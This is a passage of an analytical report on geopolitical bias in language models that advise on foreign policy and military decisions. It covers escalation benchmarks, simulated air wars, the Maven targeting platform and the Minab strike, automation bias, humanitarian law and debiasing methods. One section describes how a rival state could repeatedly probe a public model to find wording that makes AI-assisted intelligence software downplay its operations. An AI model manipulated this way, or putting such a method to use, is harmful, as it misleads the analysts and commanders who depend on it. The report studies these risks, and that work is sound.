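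Each scenario began as a draft about an unnamed Actor A and Actor B. In one, Actor A declares a border treaty void, calling it unequal, while Actor B considers the matter settled. The land holds important natural resources, so giving way would go against Actor A's interests. The model must advise Actor A either to accept the treaty or to send troops into the disputed area. Real pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, then replaced the two actors, in both orders. Across all 400 scenarios, these substitutions produced 66,473 questions.

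The questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures only how often a model picks each kind of option. In the escalation domain, the use of force means an attack, a blockade, a clash or a declaration of war. About half of the escalation scenarios also have a version with a middle option, such as a threat or a show of force. A few scenarios fit so many pairs of countries that they appear more than 1,500 times, while most appear fewer than 100 times. To give every scenario equal weight, the researchers calculated a rate for each one and averaged those rates.

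The models had to reply with a single letter, which sometimes hid what they would otherwise have advised. In one example, a commercial model invented an option D, diplomacy combined with defensive readiness, but added that it would pick the threat if it had to, so the researchers recorded a threat. When a model declined to pick any of the listed options in a nearly identical question, they recorded a refusal.

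Outsiders cannot check the full set of questions because the researchers kept it private to prevent future models from training on it. One sample question in the paper names Brazil as the opponent in the scenario but Russia in the answer options. This may be only a misprint, but if the data contained the same mistake, it would matter because the test measures how country names affect advice.

### How much the advice varied

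In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, an online dashboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time when given two options, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about 45% of the time. GPT-4o was close to Claude, while Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were much closer to Llama. A model's size could matter as much as its maker. When given three options, the small Llama model chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger model from the same family.

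The models' advice also depended on the country. Gemini, the small Llama model and Qwen2 each advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the two-option questions, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were mostly the same when Jensen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared, so the gap did not come from giving the Western countries more warlike scenarios. In the intervention domain, which ranges from disaster relief to overthrowing a government, Gemini's advice to Britain and to Russia differed by more than 10 points.

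In April 2025 the team added DeepSeek V3. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* places it at the hawkish end with Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama model, and reports that it was significantly more escalatory than GPT-4o and Claude. All eight models gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. The article links DeepSeek's results to those of another Chinese model, Qwen2, but Gemini and Llama are American, so these results are weak evidence that Chinese models are more warlike.

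The conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May 2026 but covers the same eight models. The models' developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores may not apply to those now in use.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

The closest test of newer models is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, an August 2026 paper from the same two organisations. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its 76 escalation scenarios use each of the nine nuclear-armed states as the country seeking advice. The model chooses between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

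On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Israel and India had the next lowest rates. France ranked alongside Russia, and China ranked just below Britain, so the order does not divide Western states from the rest. Every model except Claude chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

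These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they measure something different. A model could recommend conventional force more often to the United States than to other countries, but nuclear threats less often. That combination would make some sense, since a state with very strong conventional forces has less need to threaten a nuclear strike.

Changing the country had a larger effect than making the situation sound more desperate. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased a model's rate of nuclear choices by at most 8 percentage points, while the rates for North Korea and the United States differed by 21 points. But a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could easily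 mistake this random variation for an effect of the country.

An early account of the project, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* (May 2026), reported that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. In the August paper, every model did so in less than 2% of its answers, although DeepSeek still chose nuclear threats in 20%. The May account covered seven models and the August paper covered eight, so the team had changed at least part of the test. The August figures deserve more weight because the team has published the scenarios, prompts and answers behind them.

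### Bias or a record of past wars

It is reasonable to call the older pattern a bias, because the scenarios differ only in the names. The model has to say what the country should do, and a history of using force is not in itself a reason to use it again. If a model recommends an attack to Britain and restraint to China, its advice depends on something other than the facts of the scenario.

The models may instead have learned how these states behave. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the country pattern to the training data. American, British and French forces have fought in many countries since 1945, and a large English-language literature debates whether they should have. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The models also recommended uncooperative options to Russia, China and India more often than to the United States and Britain,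 and CSIS links this difference to the prominence of Western-led institutions in the training text.

This explanation fits Russia poorly. Russia has fought in Georgia, Syria and Ukraine since 2008, so a model that reproduced the historical record should recommend force to it fairly readily. Perhaps the models also learned a slant in how people write about wars, since English-language texts contain many serious arguments for Western interventions but mostly condemn Russian ones.

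Jensen and colleagues suggest that a country's type of government may influence the advice. India counts against a simple version of that theory, because it is an electoral democracy but received fewer recommendations to use force than the United States and Britain.

Some of the differences in nuclear decisions have a plausible justification. Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In a small sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those about China mentioned that promise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* therefore does not treat differences between countries as bias. The researchers argue that doing so would require a neutral reference point, which they do not have.

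It is also unclear which side the older pattern would help. Recommending force to the United States could reflect an assumption that American force is legitimate, but following the advice could draw the country into an unnecessary war. The pattern could also mislead an American planner who tried to predict China's next move by asking the model what China should do. The model would tend to recommend milder action for China than for the United States, so the planner might prepare for less resistance than China would offer.

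### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare the advice with what governments did in similar disputes. The benchmark's categories of force are adapted from the Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, a standard record of confrontations between states, so the advice is fairly easy to match to that record. The comparison should use the share of each country's disputes in which it used force. A count of wars would make the United States look readier to fight than it is, because it takes part in so many disputes.

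Suppose country P used force in 30% of comparable disputes and country Q in 20%. If a model recommends force to P in 50% of cases and to Q in 20%, its recommendation rates differ by 30 points, while the countries' historical rates differ by only 10. Even if the model had learned the historical rates perfectly, they would explain 10 of the 30 points and leave 20 unexplained.

The next step would be to give P's record, military strength and alliances to an invented country. If the model gave that country the same advice as P, those facts would explain the result. If it still recommended force more often to P, the name would also be having an effect. The researchers should also ask the model to predict what each country will do. Past behaviour is good evidence for a prediction, so a model that predicts more force from P but gives both countries the same advice is using the record appropriately.

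Two studies already make part of this comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has models play a game about sovereignty over Greenland and compares their actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The Security Council simulation by Choi and colleagues, described earlier, similarly used real votes for comparison. Neither study gives an invented country the history of a real one, which would isolate the effect of the country's name.

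### A simulated air war in three regions

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* varies the region instead of the country. In October 2025, Toby Drinkall reported 90 simulated air conflicts, in each of which one model controlled all six invented countries. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing cities. The crisis was always the same except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Three models each ran ten simulations per region.

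Drinkall counted strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, separately from strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations. Strikes on purely civilian targets break the legal rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets, whereas strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful in some circumstances.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
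|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1% of the possible total, but a single strike could be an attack on a hospital. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

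The region had no detectable effect on civilian strikes (p = 0.76), but it did affect some models' dual-use strikes. Gemini made 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. Llama made 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o made 41% more, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

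With ten simulations per region, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini's increase in the Middle East runs from 25% to 165%. Civilian strikes were much rarer, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate regional effect on them.

Geography, rather than bias about the people in each region, might explain the dual-use results. The dual-use targets included bridges and railway stations, which a model might reasonably consider less relevant to a conflict at sea. Separate results for each target would help to settle this. If geography is the reason, the gap should be large for railways and small or reversed for ports. A similar gap for every type of target would be harder to justify by geography.

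Because the countries are anonymous, the experiment cannot show whether a model would choose different targets for Israel than for Iran. The overall number of strikes may also be inflated, because half of the available actions were strikes.

### Models compared with student players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors*, which Veronika Solopova and colleagues published in March 2026, compares six models with students at several US universities. The students had played four simulations: a crisis in the Middle East, tensions between the United States and China over Taiwan, a dispute over Greenland and the Arctic, and the response to an American wildfire. Each group represented one government or organisation and made an economic, a security and a political choice in each round. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and options.

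The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the students. The wildfire simulation had only one round.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each choice had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. Four models matched them clearly more often than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

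Part of the fall may come from the study's design. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before playing the second. The models were prompted to return both rounds in a single answer, so they made their second set of choices without knowing what the students had done. The study also does not show how often two groups of students would have agreed, so a model that differed from one group may still have made a reasonable choice.

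Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation and lowest in the Arctic one. On economic questions, the students, ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour closer alignment with partners, while Claude, Mistral and Qwen more often chose sanctions or supply-chain restrictions. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students also escalated, but moderately.

The models' arguments were more alike than their choices. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. For every model, "strategic stability and de-escalation" was the main argument in 34% to 38% of explanations. Economic interests accounted for another 17% to 21%, and cooperation with other states for 12% to 16%. The differences were mostly in the supporting arguments. Claude and Mistral more often mentioned credibility and reputation, while ChatGPT and Qwen more often mentioned risk and uncertainty.

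Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models share a cooperative outlook and rarely argue in openly adversarial terms. This conclusion is less secure because the stability category also includes deterrence and the balance of power, so an argument for a naval show of force could receive the same label as an argument for withdrawing the ships. The analysis covers only the models' explanations, so it cannot show whether the students argued differently.

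The study does not swap the countries either. Each government had its own list of actions, so the results cannot show whether a model would have given China and the United States different advice in the same position. The models chose harsher measures as the crises developed, yet repeatedly used the language of stability to explain them, which suggests that a planner should look at the recommended action before the reasons for it.

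### What the tests leave out

All of these tests are much simpler than a real crisis. In the two CSIS benchmarks, a model picks one option from a short list and cannot request more information, consult an ally or attach conditions. When the nuclear researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14 of those arms-control answers, they proposed cooperation with conditions.

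In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) accept that multiple-choice questions can be useful for narrow tasks but warn against treating them as a measure of diplomatic judgement. Better tests are scarce. When Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 research records from 2018 to April 2026, they found only 12 papers that evaluated AI in foreign policy.

Most other studies of escalation do not vary the country, and their results depend heavily on the set-up. Models made nuclear threats in nearly every war game in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), whereas those in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions.

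The simulations by Drinkall and by Solopova and colleagues allow events to develop, but the models still work without the lawyers, intelligence officers and diplomats who could challenge a recommendation or ask for alternatives in a real headquarters. Those staff might also have classified reports about an opponent's forces or private messages between leaders, which could matter far more than anything a model associates with a country's name. Bad choices in a simulation also have no real consequences, such as the loss of soldiers, allies or an election.

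These conditions could make the differences between countries smaller or larger. A defence ministry could test this by giving the same invented crisis to two groups of its staff. One group would receive the advice a model wrote for their country, and the other the advice it wrote for a rival in the same position, with the names changed back. If the groups approved different plans, the country's name would still have had an effect after human review.

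## How a skewed answer can reach an intelligence or targeting decision

A model's answer normally passes through several people before it affects a military decision, and any of them may correct it, ignore it or pass it on. The Maven Smart System, an American platform for intelligence and targeting, included a language model during the 2026 war with Iran, but public accounts disagree about what the model did. No public case shows that a model's geopolitical bias changed a security decision. The best available evidence on the risk comes from how such work is organised and how people respond to a machine's advice.

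### A warning report in six stages

Suppose an allied headquarters is watching country Y, a rival, on behalf of country X, an ally. Sixty trucks carrying fuel and bridging equipment move towards Y's border with X. Y announces an exercise, and a newspaper in X describes the movement as preparation for an invasion. A local paper in Y mentions that the same unit comes every autumn. A language model helps the headquarters staff at each stage of their work.

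The model first searches several thousand documents and chooses 30 for the analyst. If it ranks English-language articles and X's newspapers above Y's local press, the article about the autumn visits may not be among the 30. The analyst sees 30 relevant documents and no sign that anything is missing. A specialist in Y's media might ask for the local paper by name. Otherwise, the usual safeguard is evidence that doesn't depend on the search, such as satellite images from previous years.

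Bias can affect how a model translates a single word. Suppose Y's defence ministry uses a term that could mean either "readiness" or "combat alert". A model trained mostly on examples of the term from articles about Y's aggression may translate it as "combat alert". Only someone who reads the original language can notice this, so linguists normally check the most important passages. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that AI might sift intercepted messages in bulk across several languages. Linguists can check only a few of thousands of messages, and which ones look important may depend on the machine translation.

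The summary can mislead by omission. Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that Y will attack, and that truck movements like this one are twice as likely before an attack as before an exercise. The odds rise to 1 to 2 (33%). Suppose also that a record of yearly visits is four times as likely if Y is only exercising. Including it would lower the odds to 1 to 8 (11%). Leaving it out therefore triples the estimated probability of an attack, although every sentence in the summary is true. An analyst who opens the original documents could notice the omission, but only if the local article passed the first stage.

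When staff ask the model what Y intends, it may apply its default assumptions about governments (the equivalent of mirror-imaging by a human analyst) or rely on a stereotype of Y. A regional specialist is most likely to object. Many intelligence services also ask a second team to argue for the rival explanation, which works best if that team does not start from the same summary.

The model then lists options: reinforcing the border, a show of force and a strike on the bridging equipment. The models in the CSIS tests recommended force more readily to some countries than to others. A model with that bias might rank the strike higher for one ally than for another. It might also leave out a private call to Y's defence ministry, though a diplomat or a lawyer would probably notice the omission. Planners who write their own list before reading the model's can compare the two.

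Finally, the commander receives one page, on which "possible preparations" may have become "preparations". The commander can ask how strong the evidence is and who disagrees, but cannot ask about a newspaper article that was left out five stages earlier. A warlike recommendation is easy to see and challenge, but an omission at the start is much harder to catch because everyone who works on the report afterwards relies on what was kept.

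### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven combines most of these stages in one program. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and the data company Palantir builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

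The platform uses two kinds of AI. Image-recognition models find objects in satellite and drone pictures and mark possible targets with a yellow box. Users can then compare the aircraft or missiles available for a strike. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary language and analyse uploaded documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Bias about countries could affect the last two tasks far more than it could affect the recognition of objects such as trucks.

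Language models have also made Maven faster. According to Manson's reporting, summarised by GZERO Media (2026), it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included them and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour, but Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

The time reviewers have to check each target affects how many errors get through. Suppose, for example, that 2% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those. At 1,000 targets a day, 20 are wrong and two get through. At 5,000 a day, 100 are wrong, and if hurried reviewers catch only 70%, 30 get through. The system proposes five times as many targets, but 15 times as many errors get through, even though the software's error rate is still 2%.

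### The language model's part in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, which used Anthropic's Claude as its language model, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts of Claude's role fall into two groups.

In the narrower account, Claude handled text and connected other tools. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarises documents. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on that helps synchronise Maven's other parts, and notes that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage predate large language models.

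Other accounts give the model a larger role. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude itself, working inside Maven, with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

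Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating Maven and Claude as the same thing. Albergotti, who describes Claude's role as modest, also reports that Maven can suggest targets. The figure of 1,000 suggested targets is close to the number that US forces struck with Maven's help on the first day, so it may refer to the whole platform's output. The account in which Claude has a smaller role has more detailed support, but bias could still have an effect if that account is right. An officer who reads Claude's summary of 50 documents depends on what the summary includes, even if another program produces the target list.

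Much of the evidence needed to settle the question is not public. The accounts leave out the instructions Claude received, the documents it searched and how often officers rejected its output, and they mention no test of whether it treated Iran differently from other states. RUSI notes that the degree of human oversight is also unclear. A test of Claude would reveal little about the model replacing it in Maven after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. When CSIS wrote, it was uncertain which company would supply that model.

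### What investigators have said about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The site had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The preliminary US investigation found that Central Command had used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

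Later reports attributed a larger role to software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), citing American press reports, added that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

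These accounts describe an old record and too much trust in a platform. None attributes the strike to a language model's bias about Iran, and there is no basis for doing so. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Staff at Central Command would have made an error of omission if they assumed that an unflagged record must be current.

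The most relevant experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Switching from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one would indicate automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because a machine gave it.

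The cadets were less prone to these distortions than the public and matched their trust more closely to the quality of the advice. Kahn and colleagues had considered the opposite result equally plausible, because officers work under time pressure and may value the accuracy they expect from a machine. They think military education and exposure to AI help explain the cadets' results, but accept that they cannot prove it.

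The comparison has several weaknesses. The cadets were taking an introductory course in international relations and had volunteered for the survey, as did 45% of the 529 whom the course director invited. The public sample was similar in age and education but came from nine countries, so nationality could also explain part of the difference. Its members had taken part in an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). That survey varied how much testing and training the human or machine adviser had supposedly received. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and an officer who reviews targets through a night shift works under very different conditions. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little research on how military staff behave with such systems.

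Target identification also has a right answer. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a missing article or a slightly loaded verb, as the staff would have to in the invented warning report. Reliable systems may make such details harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A model that is right about nearly everything but skewed on one conflict could therefore be more dangerous on that conflict than a model that makes obvious mistakes every day.

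Teaching people to distrust machines would cause other errors. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### One model in many offices

Human analysts make different mistakes, so one office often catches another's. Suppose three offices each misjudge 10% of reports. If their errors are independent, all three will misjudge about one report in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three instead adopt the answers of one model that is wrong 5% of the time, they will all misjudge about 50 reports in 1,000, even though each office makes half as many mistakes as before.

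Agreement between offices loses much of its value when they all use the same model. A commander who hears the same assessment from an intelligence cell, a planning team and an ally would normally become more confident, but all three may be repeating the same skewed answer. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence, "it is easy for design flaws to lead to outsized problems".

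The Pentagon relied on one model, Claude, to power Maven's language tools until the dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised to avoid this in future. Using several companies' models would reduce the risk only to the extent that their errors differ, and models from many developers share some tendencies, such as a lean towards the values of northern Europe and the English-speaking countries.

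Human offices are not fully independent either, because they read the same databases, attend the same courses and defer to the same senior specialists. At Minab, one outdated label passed from the Defense Intelligence Agency to Central Command and then into Maven. Offices shared errors before language models existed, but offices that use the same model can also make the same error of interpretation, even when their data differ.

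An adversary who knew a model's bias could exploit it. Y's intelligence service could describe an invented naval incident to a publicly available model thousands of times and learn which words lead it to describe a patrol as routine. Y's ministry could then use those words in its announcements before a real operation, in the hope that software in X would rank the reports as less urgent. Y could also find the kind of accusation against X that the model most readily accepts and publish many versions of it. This threat is hypothetical, and Y could not be sure that its wording would work, because a government version of the model may have different instructions and sources from the public one.

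### Bias and the law of war

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) is the fullest legal analysis of bias in targeting software. It follows up the institute's paper on definitions and, like that paper, concerns bias between groups of people rather than between states. It is based on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks, so it describes how harm could occur but not how often it does.

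Bruun and Bo describe two ways a system can harm civilians. It can mistake them for threats, or it can fail to detect them. The first error mainly threatens compliance with the principle of distinction, which permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A system that has learned to associate prepaid phones with enemy fighters may flag migrant workers who use them for ordinary reasons. A system may also classify a hunting party or a religious gathering as hostile activity.

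The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander cannot weigh the deaths of undetected civilians, because the estimate leaves them out. SIPRI gives the example of people with disabilities, who can make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and as much as 30% during a conflict. A system that relied on pre-war data could therefore underestimate their number by almost half.

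The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to take constant care to spare civilians. It is probably the most important of the three rules for decision-support systems, because people still choose whether to act. SIPRI considers it a breach of this duty, rather than of distinction, when users accept a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further. A breach does not require intent, and negligence may be enough. SIPRI also applies the duty to system design, where relying only on data from Western media could be a failure of due diligence.

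SIPRI does not sort its examples by type of AI, but the data on which each one depends suggests the following division.

| Example of bias | Type of system mainly concerned | Principle most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a gesture of surrender other than raised arms | Image recognition | Distinction |
| Failing to detect people in wheelchairs | Image recognition | Proportionality |
| Treating prepaid phones as a sign of a fighter | Analysis of communications data | Distinction |
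| Overlooking civilians who have no phones | Analysis of communications data | Proportionality |
| Learning about a conflict only from Western media | Language models | Precautions |

Most of the examples do not concern language models, and evidence about one kind of system should not be treated as evidence about another. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack in Syria in which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. The software's role was to detect a vehicle, so the case is not evidence of how a language model would describe Syria.

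A language model could still contribute to the harms SIPRI describes. It might summarise a report of armed men at a wedding as a "militant gathering", or overlook a village because its name has an unfamiliar spelling. A model's skewed view of a whole state is more likely to matter earlier, when a government decides whether an incident was an attack and whether to respond with force. The UN Charter governs that decision, which SIPRI's analysis of how wars are fought does not cover.

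### Human analysts and models compared

Replacing a model with people would not remove bias. In 1999 the CIA, using old maps, misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting American airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing tasks could speed up such errors, and said the greatest danger was that nobody would check the results.

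Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school had its own website, and an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that someone would have asked the software to look. According to Albergotti, reviewers working from outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

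A model is also easier to test for bias than a person. Researchers can give it the same incident 1,000 times with the countries swapped, without memory or fatigue affecting its answers, whereas an analyst would notice the swap by the second attempt. Once a developer finds a bias, a change to the model or its instructions can reach every user, while retraining thousands of analysts takes years. These advantages exist only if someone tests the version in use. Lewis noted that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

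A model on a classified network answers from documents it is given, which is the strongest argument against applying laboratory results to intelligence work. A good satellite image of the trucks, or an intercepted order to return to barracks on Friday, should outweigh anything the model absorbed about Y in training. That is probably right for questions of fact, but the documents offer less protection when the model has to interpret them. Smirnov's test, described earlier, produced opposite readings of a single document when only the language of the prompt changed.

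Classified sources can also be wrong. At Minab, the military's own database had an outdated label for a site that public sources showed was a school. A model instructed to trust classified records over open ones would have repeated the error even if it had no bias.

### What proof of an effect would require

To show that geopolitical bias changed a decision, investigators would need three things: the model's prompt and answer, evidence that the answer would have been different for another country in the same position, and evidence that the decision depended on the answer. No public case has all three. In the tests described in earlier sections, answers did differ by country, but the cases were invented. Reporting on the Iran war suggests that some staff relied heavily on Maven, which bears on whether decisions depended on its answers.

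The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the prompts and answers are classified. Unlike a missile that hits a school, a skewed summary also leaves no visible damage for journalists to trace. The warning about Y's trucks might lead X to move two battalions to the border. If Y sent more troops in response, the warning would appear to have been correct.

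## What reduces the bias and what governments require

No remedy tested so far reliably removes geopolitical bias. Giving a model instructions or extra sources is easy but does not change the model itself. Further training can greatly reduce a Chinese model's refusals and use of official phrases, but the bias may remain in another language or be replaced by a Western one. American, European and NATO rules mention neutrality or bias in general terms, but none requires testing whether a model treats countries alike.

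### Instructions and languages

The easiest way to reduce bias is to give the model a standing instruction to be neutral. Salnikov and colleagues found that simple instructions like this had a limited effect, and Bladon and Bent found that one weakened Qwen 2.5's preference for China but did not remove it.

Narrower instructions may work better than general requests for neutrality. Telling two Qwen models to treat every stated fact as accurate reduced the inconsistency that Abboud and colleagues measured. That instruction addressed a tendency to doubt one side's story more than the other's, which a general request for neutrality does not identify.

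Giving the model a nationality has mixed results. In the tests of cultural values, naming a country brought answers closer on average to those of that country's public, but it can move answers that were already close further away. Haslett and colleagues gave models a Chinese persona and, separately, asked their questions in Chinese. Each change only slightly reduced the models' lean towards American values.

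Asking in several languages can reveal a model's lean but not correct it. On the war in Ukraine, the models' Russian and Ukrainian scores average −57.8, but there is no more reason to consider that average correct than either score.

### Comparing models and supplying sources

An analyst can also compare how models from different countries answer the same question. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how far one model's answers deviate from those of a panel of models. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 deviated more than the panel's members in all ten categories, but the copy of the same model hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American subjects, no model stood out.

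The result depends on which models are on the panel, and most were Western. Suppose a score of 1 means full agreement with Beijing. If four Western models score 0.2 and a Chinese model scores 0.8, the Chinese model deviates from the others by 0.6. If the panel instead had four Chinese models and one Western model with the same scores, the Western model would deviate by 0.6. A lean that all the models share would not show up, which may be why none stood out on American subjects.

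Supplying sources lets the model base its answer on them instead of on what it learned in training. The evidence for this is mostly qualitative. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking how to organise protests across borders, without naming a country. The downloaded version answered as if the user were in China and had to obey Chinese law, while the version with web search drew on international sources.

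Search did not remove all of the bias, however. When the researchers asked the online version for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, its first recommendation in all six attempts was a study tour run by two universities, one of which has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity aimed at foreigners. A vetted library would keep out some material of this kind, as well as the Russian state sources that AI search assistants cited during Latvia's election. But its contents would still reflect the judgement of whoever chose them, and it would not determine how the model interprets a document.

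### Retraining Chinese models

Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects can last through every later conversation. In the broadest comparison of retrained models, *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 politically sensitive questions, in Chinese, to 17 Chinese models, four Western ones and four that Japanese companies had built by retraining Qwen. The Chinese models refused or hedged in 40.7% of their answers, the Japanese ones in 11.7% and the Western ones in 5.8%.

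The four models behind the Japanese average varied widely. Two never refused or hedged, while the others did so in 11% and 35.7% of their answers. One of them described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. All four had received further training on Japanese text, so this training alone cannot explain why some kept more of the original behaviour than others.

Refusals are also a crude measure of political lean. Ito and Takaguchi counted set phrases such as "I cannot answer", a method that would miss a fluent answer repeating the official position. Some of the questions asked for help spreading false information, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of them, and one Chinese model, Baichuan 7B, refused none.

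The American company Perplexity set out to remove the Chinese government's influence from DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. They then trained the model on factual answers to these prompts. The company has not disclosed the exact sources of the answers. It describes the resulting model, *R1 1776*, as unbiased and reports testing it on more than 1,000 examples.

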